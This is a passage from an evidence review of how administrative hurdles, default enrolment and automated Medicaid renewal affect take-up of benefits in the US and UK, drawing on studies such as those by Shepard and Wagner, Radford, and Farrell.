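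The French meetings had failed in a similar way with health benefits, because the help did not cover the part that another agency handled. Both cases fit Currie's argument that removing one barrier achieves little while others remain. Louisiana moved SNAP to the health department in October 2025, but putting two programmes in one department does not by itself remove the second appointment.

Most participants found the website through Google advertisements, and all were already applying for help. They may have been more willing than other eligible families to apply for a second programme.

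### A single box to tick in Massachusetts

If the remaining steps are what stop people, removing most of them at once should have a larger effect. Ericson, Layton and colleagues tested this in Massachusetts, where the state first decides whether someone qualifies for subsidised health insurance and the person then has to choose a plan. Only about half of those who qualify do so. The experiment, reported in *Reducing Administrative Barriers Increases Take-up of Subsidized Health Insurance Coverage*, covered people who had qualified but not chosen a plan and who already received an email reminder twice a month.

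The researchers added three kinds of letter. A generic letter reminded people that they qualified. A personalised letter also told them what plans would cost them. The third was the personalised letter with boxes next to the plans, so that recipients could tick one and post the letter back in a prepaid envelope. Comparing the second and third letters therefore isolates the effect of the simpler form. J-PAL's *The Effect of Behavioral Nudges via Mailed Letters on Subsidized Health Insurance*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomized trials, gives results for 43,000 households.

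| Letter | Everyone | People offered a free plan | People who would have to pay a premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter (emails only) | 30.4% enrolled | 27.3% enrolled | 31.1% enrolled |
| Generic reminder | Up 1.3 points | No measurable change | Up 1.2 points |
| Personalised reminder | Up 2.3 points | No measurable change | Up 2.6 points |
| Personalised reminder with a box to tick | Up 3.2 points | Up 6.1 points | Up 2.4 points |

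The average effect of the box is modest because the box had a large effect on one group and none on the other. Among people who could get a free plan, reminders made no measurable difference, but the box, which gave them a quicker way to accept, raised enrolment by 6.1 points. Those who got the box were also more likely to stay insured over time than similar people who got only a reminder.

For people who had to pay a premium, the box had no effect beyond that of the personalised letter. They still had to arrange the payments. McIntyre, Shepard and Layton (2024), in *Small Marketplace Premiums Pose Financial And Administrative Burdens*, argue that paying a monthly bill can be an administrative burden even when people can easily afford it. So a government that wants to simplify enrolment has to consider how people pay as well as how they apply.

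Despite the letters, more than 65% of the people in the experiment did not enrol. J-PAL suggests studying more aggressive policies, such as placing eligible people in a plan by default, as Massachusetts once did.

### Twelve weeks of Pension Credit without a claim

Even a tick-box form requires people to make a claim. In the winter of 2010–11, DWP temporarily paid Pension Credit to a small group of pensioners without requiring one. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of the Pension Credit Payment Study* (Radford, 2012), analysts combined the department's records with council benefit data and tax records to estimate who was missing out and how much they were due. About 1.2 million people appeared to be missing out.

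DWP picked 2,000 of them at random, half of whom were due about £18 a week or less. It excluded people who had died or recently claimed, and a few others, and paid the remaining 1,838 their estimated entitlement straight into their bank accounts for 12 weeks. It sent a letter at the start explaining the payments and how to claim, and another before the last payment warning that the money was about to stop and repeating how to claim. Only 17 people opted out.

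DWP referred another 2,000 randomly chosen people to its visiting service, whose staff visit people at home and help them complete a claim. About 1,080 of the 2,000 got a visit. Everyone else on the list got no special attention. Radford counted successful claims up to late August 2011, about five months after the study ended.

| | Paid for 12 weeks | Referred for a home visit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
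| People | 2,000 | 2,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Later made a successful claim | 8.6% (171) | 13.1% (261) | 2.9% |
| Total cost | £652,800 | £147,120 | – |
| Cost per successful claim | About £3,800 | About £600 | – |
| Cost per extra successful claim | About £5,800 | About £720 | – |

Radford's costs per claim include people who would have claimed anyway. The last row excludes them by subtracting 58 claims from each group, the number expected from 2,000 people at a claim rate of 2.9%.

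The automatic payments raised later take-up by 5.7 percentage points, and the visits raised it by 10.2. DWP's press release on the results, *Mass means-testing has failed pensioners*, said that automatic payment "only increased take-up by 8.6 per cent". But 8.6 per cent is the share of the group who claimed, including those who would have claimed without the payments.

The two costs also differ in kind, because the £147,120 paid for staff and travel, while the £652,800 was benefit money that went to pensioners. If DWP estimated their entitlement correctly, they should already have been getting that money. Radford did not check the accuracy of the estimates for the people in the study, but she reports that earlier analysis had found the records too incomplete to pay Pension Credit accurately without a claim.

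So some of the people on the list must have been ineligible, but it is hard to say how many. If every extra claim in the visits group came from someone who got a visit, only about one visit in five led to an extra claim, even with an official there to fill in the form. But only 1.8% of the people paid had a claim that had failed or was still in progress when Radford did her analysis, compared with 8.6% who had a successful claim. Some people may not have claimed because they expected to fail.

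Only 13.4% of people in the payment group contacted DWP about Pension Credit, and 12.7% put in a claim. That 12.7% includes 2.3% who did not finish the claim because they died, withdrew or dropped out for another reason. Couples and people without savings were a little more likely to claim, but no type of pensioner responded much more than the rest.

*Evaluation of the Pension Credit payment study*, by Radford, Holland and colleagues, concludes in its official summary that the payments brought marginal gains at significant cost. That is a fair judgement of the payments as a way of prompting people to claim. Steve Webb, the pensions minister, went further and used the results to argue for replacing much of the means-tested system with a flat-rate pension. But the study did not test what would happen if the payments continued. While they lasted, about 92% of the group got their money and hardly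 anyone refused it. Take-up collapsed when DWP brought back the claim form. That is a reason to doubt temporary payments, and if anything it favours permanent ones, provided the records are good enough to pay the right people.

The temporary payment also gave people little incentive to make a formal claim during the 12 weeks it lasted, as Radford notes, and many of the claims in this group came after it ended.

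### Why most of them did not claim

DWP also commissioned interviews with 40 of the people it had paid, which are reported in *Qualitative evaluation of the Pension Credit payment study* (2012). Maplethorpe, Kotecha and Arthur chose the interviewees to cover a range of ages, amounts and outcomes: 22 had not claimed, 11 had claimed successfully and 7 had claimed unsuccessfully. The interviews can show what reasons people had, but not how common each reason was.

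Some mistook the payments for a one-off bonus, like the annual Winter Fuel Payment, and did not realise they could get the money permanently. "It was a gift from the government," one man said. Others thought that everyone in the study had received the same amount, and said they would have thought harder about claiming if they had known DWP had worked out a figure for them. Some believed they had missed a deadline. These problems came largely from the study's design, and clearer letters might have fixed them.

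Other people understood the offer but thought they did not qualify. Those whom DWP had turned down before tended to assume nothing had changed, even after it had paid them for 12 weeks. People with savings or a job doubted that the rules covered them, and self-employed people worried that they would have to pay money back if their income changed. Maplethorpe and colleagues point out that the payments were based on estimates, so some people who thought they were ineligible were probably right.

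Some people felt they were managing well enough, or that others deserved the money more. Some were put off by the questions about their finances, or by the phone. Several had been caring for a sick husband or wife, or were grieving, and had no energy for another form. A few had forgotten.

The payments did persuade some people. A few had never heard of Pension Credit, and others had missed the money once it stopped. Some said a payment was more convincing than a letter, because they often got worthless letters promising money.

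Embarrassment came up too, but it did not make people want to refuse the money. Some who found it demeaning to ask for help said they would rather be paid without having to ask, as they had been in the study. Most interviewees were happy for the government to work out their entitlement from records it already held. Among the least happy with the idea were people who had claimed after the payments and been turned down. The government had paid them for 12 weeks because they seemed to qualify, then rejected their claims.

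## Automatic enrolment: evidence from rule changes

The British pensioners who got Pension Credit without claiming it were paid for only 12 weeks. Evidence on permanent schemes comes mainly from rule changes. The best-studied change was in Massachusetts, which enrolled poor applicants in free health insurance by default, stopped, resumed for three months, then stopped again.

### A default that Massachusetts switched off

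From 2006 to 2013 Massachusetts ran Commonwealth Care, a subsidised insurance market for low-income adults with no other cover. People below the federal poverty line could join any of its plans for free. They filled in a six-page application, often with help from a social worker or hospital staff. If they qualified, the state wrote to them and asked them to choose a plan by phone, online or by post. Until mid-2009, it chose a plan for anyone who did not reply within 14 days. Then the recession left the programme short of money, and officials ended this automatic enrolment to cut spending. After that, people who did not reply stayed uninsured.

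Before the change, 34% of new enrollees below the poverty line had joined by default. Afterwards new enrolment in this group fell by 33%, according to Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*

The recession might have changed enrolment anyway, so they compared this group with people earning between one and two times the poverty line, who had to choose a plan throughout. The method, known as difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

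effect of the rule = change in new enrolment below the poverty line − change in new enrolment just above it

Each change is a percentage of that group's earlier average. If sign-ups had fallen by 40% in the poorer group and by 7% in the other, the estimate would be 33%, on the assumption that whatever caused the 7% fall affected both groups.

The two groups had moved in parallel before the change, so it is reasonable to assume they would have kept doing so without it. The state also restored the default from April to June 2010, after the programme came in under budget. Enrolment among people below the poverty line jumped to about its old level, then dropped when the default ended again. Any other cause of these shifts would have had to start and stop on the same dates. Shepard and Wagner excluded non-citizens because the state cut their eligibility in October 2009, soon after the main change.

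The number of people who chose a plan themselves barely changed when the default ended. If many had been leaving the choice to the state on purpose, more would have started choosing for themselves.

The total number of people insured fell by about 24%, less than new enrolment did, because people who joined by default stayed for 12 months on average and the others for more than 16. Shepard and Wagner calculate that raising premiums by about $470 a year would have had a similar effect. That comparison is rough, because the evidence on prices comes from better-off people in the same market who paid for their cover. The tick-box letter that Ericson and colleagues later tried in Massachusetts raised enrolment by only six percentage points, even among people offered a free plan.

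### Why people left free insurance unclaimed

Everyone in the study had already applied, so most of them must have known about the programme and been willing to ask for it. The number of plans does not seem to have put them off, since 34% of new enrollees still joined by default in areas with only one plan. Few already had private insurance. According to state insurance records, it overlapped with only about 3% of the months that people spent in Commonwealth Care.

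Shepard and Wagner think it more likely that people overlooked the letter or did not understand that they had to act. Some may never have received it. About a third of enrollees had a different zip code on their first medical bill from the one the exchange held, and they were about three percentage points more likely to have joined by default. The difference is small, so wrong addresses probably explain only part of the problem. People coming from Medicaid, which had not required them to choose a plan, joined by default more often than others (39% against 31%).

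### The argument for ordeals and a reply to it

People who joined by default were about four years younger than those who chose a plan and a third less likely to have a chronic illness. They were also slightly poorer and more likely to live in a deprived area. Their medical care cost $228 a month, compared with $408 for those who chose a plan, so ending the default raised the average cost of new enrollees by about 15%.

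Some economists would regard this as a useful effect of the hurdle. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that the effort of applying deters people who would gain little from a benefit. The government can then spend the money it saves on those who need it, without officials having to tell the two groups apart.

Shepard and Wagner's objection does not depend on forms being harder for needier people. Even if the hurdle does keep out the people who value insurance least, they may also be the people who cost least to insure. Suppose V is what a person's cover is worth to society and C is what it costs the government, after any savings elsewhere. Covering that person is worthwhile if V is greater than C. The quality of the sorting is then

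(average V of people who get past the hurdle − average V of people who do not) − (average C of people who get past it − average C of people who do not)

If everyone costs the same, the second bracket is zero, and the traditional argument holds whenever the hurdle keeps out people with a low V. Shepard and Wagner give the example of free chlorine for treating drinking water. In health insurance, being ill raises both V and C, so the second bracket can cancel out the first. These are their main estimates for Massachusetts:

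| Dollars per person per month | Chose a plan | Joined by default |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the person | 129 | 93 |
| Savings to private hospitals on unpaid care | 88 | 49 |
| Total value (V) | 217 | 143 |
| Medical spending | 408 | 228 |
| Government savings on unpaid care | −154 | −86 |
| Net public cost (C, rounded) | 255 | 142 |
| Value per dollar of net cost | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Cover was worth $74 a month more for people who got past the hurdle than for those it kept out, but it also cost $113 a month more. The sorting was therefore counterproductive, since the net value of cover was $39 a month lower for the people who got through. Their cover was worth less than it cost, while cover for the people kept out was worth about what it cost.

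Shepard and Wagner call the main reason for this an "adverse selection tax". They calculate it by multiplying the correlation between value and cost by the standard deviation of cost divided by that of value. In Massachusetts this is 0.70 × (246 ÷ 156), or about 1.10. On average, an extra dollar of value comes with an extra $1.10 of cost, which more than offsets the gain from selecting people who value the insurance more.

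The estimates of how much people valued insurance are the weakest part of the calculation. Because the plans were free, there is no direct evidence of what people in the study would have paid. Shepard and Wagner based the estimates on what better-off enrollees of the same age, sex and health were willing to pay, then adjusted for differences they could not observe. If they assume instead that the hurdle kept out the people in each of those groups who valued insurance least, the conclusion reverses and the hurdle helps.

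In the table, a dollar of benefit to a poor person also has the same value as a dollar of public money, so neither group's cover is worth more than it costs. If policymakers value a dollar to these enrollees at more than about $1.30, as many would for people this poor, covering everyone becomes worthwhile and the hurdle no longer serves a useful purpose.

Help with SNAP applications in Pennsylvania brought in people who were healthier and better off than those who enrolled unaided. The Massachusetts default also brought in healthier people, but they were poorer. Shepard and Wagner think similar findings can have different implications in different programmes. People due small SNAP payments tend to have higher incomes, so losing them may matter less. People due a small EITC are often low earners without children, who may need the money badly.

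### A default against a larger subsidy

Governments can also raise enrolment by cutting premiums. In Massachusetts, cuts of $38 or $39 a month raised enrolment by 32% to 36% among people above the poverty line, similar to the increase the default produced among people below it. But for every person who joined because of a premium cut, about three who already had insurance also got the discount. The default involved no extra spending on people who would have enrolled anyway.

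Each newly insured person cost the public $142 a month through the default and $221 to $236 a month through larger subsidies. By Shepard and Wagner's figures, $1 million covers 7,024 people for a month through the default and 4,238 to 4,530 through subsidies, so the default covers 55% to 66% more. For a full year, $1 million would cover fewer than 600 people even with the default.

The discounts save money for people on modest incomes. When Shepard and Wagner count these savings as a benefit, the default returns $1.00 in value for each public dollar, and the three premium cuts return between $0.74 and $1.27. The default is the cheaper way to insure more people, but not necessarily the better use of money overall.

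Massachusetts brought back a similar form of automatic enrolment in April 2022, partly because of its discussions with the researchers.

### Keeping people who miss a premium

A default can also keep insured people covered. In Massachusetts, some people above the poverty line had to pay a premium. If they fell behind, the state moved them to a free plan when one was available, instead of ending their cover, and kept them there until they cancelled or no longer qualified. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner (2021), in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?*, found that this "automatic retention" switched 14% of consumers a year, and that the people it kept tended to be healthy and cheap to insure.

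The 14% is the share of people the state moved, some of whom might otherwise have caught up with their payments or signed up again. Even so, it suggests many people would have been at risk of losing cover over a missed payment. Both policies applied at what McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner (2022), in *Automatic Health Insurance Policies and Coverage Outcomes*, describe as moments of transition, when people may become uninsured unless they complete a small administrative step.

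### From disability and old-age payments to SNAP

Massachusetts could insure people without their having to do anything more. A programme that pays through a card also has to get people to use the card, as some states found when they tried to enrol more older people in SNAP.

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a federal cash benefit for older and disabled Americans with very little money. Almost everyone on SSI qualifies for SNAP, but *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs* (Kleinman, 2026) reports that only about 40% of SSI recipients aged 60 and over in its survey data were getting it. Between 1995 and 2010, 18 states adopted Combined Application Projects, which shortened the SNAP application for people on SSI and dropped the interview.

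Kleinman compared SSI recipients in those states with recipients elsewhere, before and after the change. Because states that simplified SNAP might also have been helping in other ways, Kleinman then compared single people with married couples in states where only people living alone could use the new process, and finally combined the two comparisons. Together, the results suggest that the projects raised SNAP take-up by 8 to 13 percentage points. Enrolment in Medicaid and in a heating-assistance programme did not change noticeably, so a general improvement in access to benefits is a less likely explanation.

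Survey data on SNAP are unreliable because about a third of recipients do not report getting it. Kleinman therefore checked the results against administrative counts of people on both programmes. These counts also rose, but it is unclear by how much, because Kleinman gives the rise as 46% to 51% in a table and more than 65% in the text.

States chose different formats, and Kleinman estimated a separate effect for each:

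| Format | What the state did | Estimated rise in take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mailed form | Sent SSI recipients a short SNAP application | 7 points |
| Joint application | Let people join SNAP while applying for SSI | 9 points |
| Automatic enrolment | Opened SNAP cases for people on SSI and sent them a payment card | 15 points |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Joint application may have had limited reach because it helped only new SSI applicants, although some of these states also mailed forms to existing recipients.

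Only New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania used automatic enrolment, and they chose to, so something else about those states could account for part of its larger effect. In the two comparisons that use married couples, the advantage over mailed forms also shrinks to three or four points and could be due to chance.

Even with automatic enrolment, take-up rose only from about 45% to 60%. In New York, people joined by using the card in a shop, and the state treated a card left unused for 90 days as a refusal. Some people may never have received the card or understood what it was for. Distance from shops seems to have mattered too. Across the states with joint application or automatic enrolment, these policies had only 20% to 30% as much effect in areas with poor access to food shops as they had elsewhere. Kleinman found a gap in the same direction in the three automatic-enrolment states alone,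 but it could have been chance.

Take-up rose somewhat more among people whose characteristics suggested they were more likely to go short of food. That would be the opposite of the Pennsylvania result, but the differences are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### From SNAP to children's Medicaid

A 2009 federal law introduced Express Lane Eligibility, which lets a state use another programme's findings when it decides whether a child qualifies for Medicaid. For example, the state can rely on SNAP's finding that a family's income is low enough, even though the two programmes define a household differently and allow different deductions.

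Louisiana was the first state to use the law for automatic enrolment (Dorn, Hill and Adams, 2012). In late 2009 officials matched SNAP and Medicaid records and found more than 10,000 children who were on SNAP but had no public health cover. To avoid enrolling anyone twice, the system automatically opened cases only for children who had been on Medicaid or its sister programme before, and staff checked the rest by hand. Many of these children had therefore lost cover in the past, some perhaps while still eligible.

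The state wrote to the parents and let them opt out by phone. Fewer than 1% did. Federal officials then decided that the state could treat silence as consent to share the records but not to enrol a child. Louisiana therefore sent each child a Medicaid card, with a letter explaining that using it would count as consent.

By December 2010 Louisiana had sent out 20,589 cards, and families had used 11,149 of them (54%). Over the same year, 89% of all children on Medicaid in the state used some care. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the new children had their cards for only part of the year, and a healthy child may have had no reason to use one. Most families who never used the card lost coverage at the first renewal.

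Some of the children would have joined Medicaid anyway once they fell ill, but others probably would not have, because their parents didn't know they qualified. About 12% of the children who used their cards also had insurance through a parent's employer, compared with about 5% of all children on Medicaid in an earlier year. In a focus group, one parent asked, "You can use your wife's insurance and Medicaid together?!?" The researchers spoke to only 11 parents, none of them from families who had left their cards unused.

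The share of Medicaid-eligible children without insurance fell from 5.3% in 2009 to 2.9% in 2011, and state officials credited the new scheme because they had changed no other policy. But the rate had already fallen from 12% in 2003, and there was no comparison state. The number of uninsured children fell by about 16,000, which is more than the number who had used cards by the end of 2010, so later enrolments, better renewals or survey error must account for some of the fall.

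Processing an ordinary application cost Louisiana about $116, while enrolling a child from SNAP records cost $12 to $15. Dorn and colleagues put the net saving on enrolment in 2010 at $1.0 million to $1.1 million, assuming that every child who used a card would otherwise have applied. That assumption implies that the scheme did not raise take-up at all, and every extra child it did bring in reduces the saving. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that some of these families would have made emergency applications, which cost more than average. Dorn had advised the state on the scheme before studying it.

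By early 2011 the state was moving to a simpler method, in which parents ticked a box on the SNAP form to sign up their children. Officials reported good early results, but one parent in the focus groups had worried that people would miss the box and lose out.

Other states might find the scheme harder to copy. *Case Study of Louisiana's Express Lane Eligibility* (Dorn, Wilkinson and Benatar, 2014), written for the federal health department, explains that the scheme built on earlier work to streamline enrolment. Louisiana used SNAP records again when it extended Medicaid to more adults in June 2016. KFF's *Becoming Healthy Louisiana* (2016) reports 233,794 new enrollees in the first month, which it attributes largely to those records and to automatic transfers from other state programmes. Some of these enrollees would presumably have applied in the following months anyway.

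### People who have not applied for anything

People in all these schemes had already dealt with a benefits office. Massachusetts applicants had completed a six-page form, older people in New York were on SSI, and parents in Louisiana had applied for SNAP, which those in focus groups generally found harder than applying for Medicaid. People who have never applied for anything may be less interested in a benefit, less trusting of the government or harder to find in its records. The Massachusetts default covered about 14,900 more people, equal to 24% of the uninsured adults below the poverty line who were probably eligible, but it could not help those who had never sent in the form.

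One randomized trial compared automatic enrolment with requiring an initial application, and its result favours the application. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) studied a cash programme for poor families in Indonesia in *Self-Targeting*. In some villages, staff visited households and enrolled those that passed a test based on what they owned. In the others, people had to apply before staff gave them the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages that required an application.

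One possible explanation is that some better-off households pass a test of possessions. If they are less likely to apply, requiring an application screens out some of the people the test wrongly passes. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the state had already checked people's incomes, and the extra step kept out people it knew to be eligible. Shepard and Wagner's objection is also weaker where each family costs the government a similar amount.

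However, a benefit that requires an application can have poorer recipients on average without reaching more poor people, because some eligible families never apply.

Alatas and colleagues found that requiring people to apply improved targeting, but making them travel further to apply did not improve it more. Castell and colleagues describe an Indonesian study that appears to be this one, but they attribute the better targeting to distance.

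Because staff assessed families through home visits, the trial did not test enrolment from government records.

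## Automatic renewal of Medicaid

Automatic enrolment does little for people who drop out again at the first review, as many of the Louisiana children did. Federal law requires states to automate this review too. Before asking anyone on Medicaid for paperwork, a state must try to confirm from its own records that the person still qualifies.

### How a renewal works

At least 60 days before a person's cover runs out, the state usually starts checking whether they still qualify. Its eligibility system looks for recent income information, such as the wages employers report each quarter, tax data, Social Security records and what the household has reported to SNAP. If the person's income is within the limit that applies to them, the state extends the cover and sends a letter confirming it. This "takes a 50-page packet away from a person", as Danny Mintz of the nonprofit Code for America put it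 in StateScoop's *States are racing to update their 'ex parte' Medicaid systems*.

If the records are missing or suggest that the person earns too much, the state sends a form and may ask for payslips. If the person replies, the state decides the case on the facts, but anyone who doesn't reply in time loses cover through a procedural denial, as many people did in Indiana, without the state learning whether they qualified.

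In 2023, 14 states checked income against fewer than three data sources, while nine used six or seven, according to *Trends in Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder*, which examined how renewals affected patients. The order of the sources also matters, because a system that relies on an outdated source first may send a form to someone whom a newer source would have cleared.

### The restart in 2023

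In March 2020 the federal government offered states extra Medicaid money if they generally removed nobody during the pandemic. The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states then had to review everyone's eligibility. By 11 August more than 4.5 million people had lost coverage, three-quarters of them for procedural reasons, according to Benefits Data Trust's *Strategies for States to Improve Ex Parte Renewals* (2023). By September 2024 the total was about 25 million, or 31% of the nearly 81 million people enrolled. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* puts the share removed for procedural reasons at nearly 70%.

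Nobody knows how many of those people still qualified, because the states never decided their cases. Some had found jobs with insurance and had no reason to return the form. But McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*, a report from Harvard's school of public health, that new applications rose more in states with high rates of procedural denial. We would expect this if many of the people removed were eligible and had to apply again.

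States varied widely in how much they automated renewal. In July 2023, Pennsylvania renewed less than 5% of people automatically and Oregon 86%, according to Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. Some other published rates count only the people who kept their cover, which can make automation look more common than it was. By that measure, rates in October 2023 ranged from 2% in Wyoming to 99% in North Carolina. If 100 people are due for renewal, and a state renews 40 automatically, renews 10 after they send in a form and removes the other 50, it has automated 80% of its successful renewals but only 40% of all the cases it decided.

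Farrell notes that even states with similar written policies had quite different rates. Much of the difference seems to have come from how their software applied the rules.

### Systems that judged whole households

The most serious fault discovered in 2023 was that many states' systems ran the automatic check on the household as a whole. States have to judge each person separately, because children qualify for Medicaid at higher household incomes than their parents do.

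Suppose a mother's pay has risen above the limit for adults, but her two children are still well below the limit for children. The system should renew the children's coverage immediately and ask only the mother for more information. Under the faulty design, her result stopped the renewal for all three, and the family got a form. If she threw the form away because she correctly concluded that she no longer qualified, her children lost their coverage too.

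In August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told every state to look for the fault. In September it announced that 30 states had found it and that nearly 500,000 children and other people would get their coverage back. That figure covers people removed in the first few months of the reviews. CMS also told the affected states to stop removing people in this way until they had fixed the problem. Many states worked on renewing each person individually and used temporary protections in the meantime, according to a guide on the legal site JD Supra.

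Before the pandemic, a fault like this could easily go unnoticed because states did not have to report renewal results in detail. Researchers who looked for 2019 figures found usable data in only 13 states.

### Repairing the software

The US Digital Service, a federal unit of engineers, designers and product managers, sent a team of six to help states with their renewals. Over about a year it worked with CMS in eight states that together had more than 40% of the country's Medicaid enrollees. In each state the team followed one month's renewals through the software to see where people dropped out, then spent four to six weeks preparing repairs with state staff and the private companies that ran the systems. Farrell, who was a product lead at the Digital Service, describes several of the faults:

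- Software multiplied a quarter's income by 12 to get a year's income, when it should have multiplied by four. Someone who earned $4,500 in a quarter would appear to earn $54,000 a year instead of $18,000.
- State staff did not realise that they could use SNAP data to confirm income.
- Systems denied children because their parents were ineligible.
- Hawaii's system contained unnecessary conditions that kept cases out of the automatic process. The vendor removed them in two weeks, and a state official said the automatic renewal rate rose by 15% the next month.

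The team also rewrote confusing notices and redesigned envelopes. These are small repairs, and none of them changed who was entitled to Medicaid.

Farrell and four academics, Pamela Herd, Eric Giannella, Jeremy Barofsky and Donald Moynihan, estimated the effect in a paper in the journal *Health Affairs* in November 2025. They used the monthly reports that states had to send to CMS, covering March 2023 to March 2024 according to TechTarget. They compared the change in four of the eight states (California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin) with the change in states that had no help from the team, and adjusted for differences in state policies and trends. Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025) summarises the results:

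| Share of people due for renewal | Estimated effect of the help |
|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | Up 21.6 points |
| Renewed by any route | Up 7.7 points |
| Procedural denials | Down by just over 8 points (8.3 in Farrell's account) |

The first two rows show that for every 100 extra automatic renewals, about 36 people (7.7 ÷ 21.6) kept cover they would otherwise have lost. The other 64 would have renewed anyway by form, and the check saved them that work. Automation also saved caseworkers time. StateScoop reports that in Minnesota, where Code for America worked on a separate project, partly automated case selection, automatic notices and other changes cut the average time caseworkers spent on each renewal from 70 minutes to 11.

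Procedural denials fell by about as much as renewals rose, so most of the people who avoided a procedural denial because of the repairs stayed on Medicaid.

The team worked in only four states, where automation was going badly, and states with unusually poor results tend to improve somewhat without help. But other states were also under federal pressure to automate more during the same months, and the comparison already subtracts their gains. The timing also suggests that the team's work helped. Farrell says that rates often jumped within a month, soon after new software went live, which a gradual trend would not produce.

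Farrell was also evaluating his own work, since he helped to lead the project and co-wrote the study. He now argues that states should hire more technologists of their own. The data came from the states, which leaves less room for bias, but the researchers still chose the comparison states and the adjustments. A replication covering all eight states, by people who had no part in the project, would be useful.

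Renewal rates also don't measure how many of the extra people still qualified. Correcting a multiplication error shouldn't keep ineligible people enrolled, but relying on older income data could. This matters increasingly to states because, from October 2029, they face mandatory federal penalties if erroneous spending exceeds 3% of the total.

### Earlier data that point the other way

Figures from 13 states in 2019 do not show that states with more automated renewals had fewer procedural denials. *Variation in Procedural Denials of Medicaid Eligibility Across States* reports a median rate of 11.1% in states that automated at least three-quarters of renewals and 3.5% in states that automated less than a quarter, though the difference could be due to chance. States that sent prefilled forms had significantly higher procedural denial rates than states that did not.

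Filling in someone's form probably doesn't make them less likely to return it. More likely, states adopted these measures because their results were bad, or the states differed in some other way. A comparison at one point in time can't separate these explanations. The Digital Service study is better evidence on this question because it followed the same states before and after a change. The older data do suggest that a high automatic renewal rate doesn't guarantee that the rest of the process works.

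*Duration and Continuity of Medicaid Enrollment Before the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that automatic reviews were associated with less churn but also with shorter average periods of coverage. One possible reason for the shorter periods is that states that routinely check records also find more people whose incomes have risen.

### Work requirements from 2027

The automatic check will have to do much more under a federal budget law passed in 2025. From 1 January 2027, the law applies a work requirement to adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, which covers people with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. They must work, train, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or qualify for an exemption, for example because they are pregnant, have a child under 14 or are "medically frail". States must also review these adults' eligibility every six months instead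 of every twelve.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the new work requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034. CMS projects that 15% of enrollees will lose cover, 9% because they do not meet the requirement and 6% because of paperwork, according to a note by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Evidence from Arkansas, which tried a work requirement in 2018, suggests that paperwork may cause a much larger share of the losses. More than 95% of the people subject to that state's rules already met them or should have been exempt. The new rules differ from Arkansas's, but it is hard to see why nearly twice the share of people should fail to meet them.

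States can use existing records to check whether many people meet Medicaid's work rules or are exempt, without asking them to fill in forms. Wage records are the simplest to use. A state can accept monthly earnings of $580, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, as proof without knowing the hours worked. Someone earning $15 an hour reaches that amount after 39 hours. SNAP records can identify people who are exempt because they already face that programme's work rules, and who may make up about a third of those affected. Medical claims can show pregnancy or addiction treatment, which are also grounds for exemption.

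Each source has gaps. Employers' quarterly reports leave out most self-employed and gig workers. They also arrive late. If someone's cover ends in June 2027, the state may run its check in April, before it has the wages for January to March. Prescription claims can reach the state within days, but claims for doctors' visits often take three months and some take a year. To count someone as medically frail under the federal rules of June 2026, the state must show both a diagnosis and that the condition limits the person's ability to meet the requirement. Commercial payroll databases are more current, but they can cost up to $15 a search and miss many workers. States can also ask people for permission to look at their bank or payroll accounts, and 7% responded when Louisiana piloted such a tool.

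In 2023, some of the most useful waivers let states renew people who reported no income and for whom the databases returned nothing, since having no income is consistent with qualifying for Medicaid. Under a work requirement, however, a person with no recorded wages seems not to comply. In *Implementing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), KFF therefore expects these waivers to be less useful. The new check also requires facts that Medicaid never had to collect, such as whether someone is a student or cares for a disabled relative.

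If the state can't confirm that someone is working or exempt, it has to tell them, and they then have 30 days to supply proof, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

McIntyre and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how states can avoid removing people who comply with Medicaid requirements, and concluded that checking records is the most effective method. They point to Arkansas, which enforced a requirement, and New Hampshire, which came close to enforcing one before suspending it. Those states cleared between half and two-thirds of the affected people automatically. Most of the rest lost their cover in Arkansas, or would have in New Hampshire. Even a state that cleared two-thirds would remove more than one in six of those affected, if the people it could not clear responded the same way.

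Outreach does not seem able to make up the difference. In Wisconsin, researchers randomly assigned recorded phone calls to people whom the state couldn't renew automatically during the 2023 reviews. The calls raised renewals from 68% to 69%, a small gain compared with the 7.7 points in the Digital Service states. The calls were cheap, though, and a commercial vendor judged only about half the phone numbers to be correct, so a more intensive effort might do better. McIntyre and colleagues also advise against spending heavily on job programmes, because so few people need them to comply.

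They doubt that many states can build the necessary links in time. The law gives states a total of $200 million to implement the requirement, while Georgia alone spent more than $50 million on its own version. In 2027 states may accept people's own declarations for most activities and exemptions, which should make the first year easier. From 2028 they will have much less freedom to do so.

### The first results from Nebraska

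Nebraska introduced its Medicaid work requirement early, on 1 May 2026 for new applicants and 1 July for people already enrolled. It looked better prepared than most states. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that it runs its own eligibility system, which most states contract out, and that in September 2025 it automatically renewed 88% of those who kept their cover, though the average over the previous six months was 69%. According to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*, officials expected to clear about 72% of the 70,000 people affected using databases. That would leave nearly 20,000 who had to send in information themselves.

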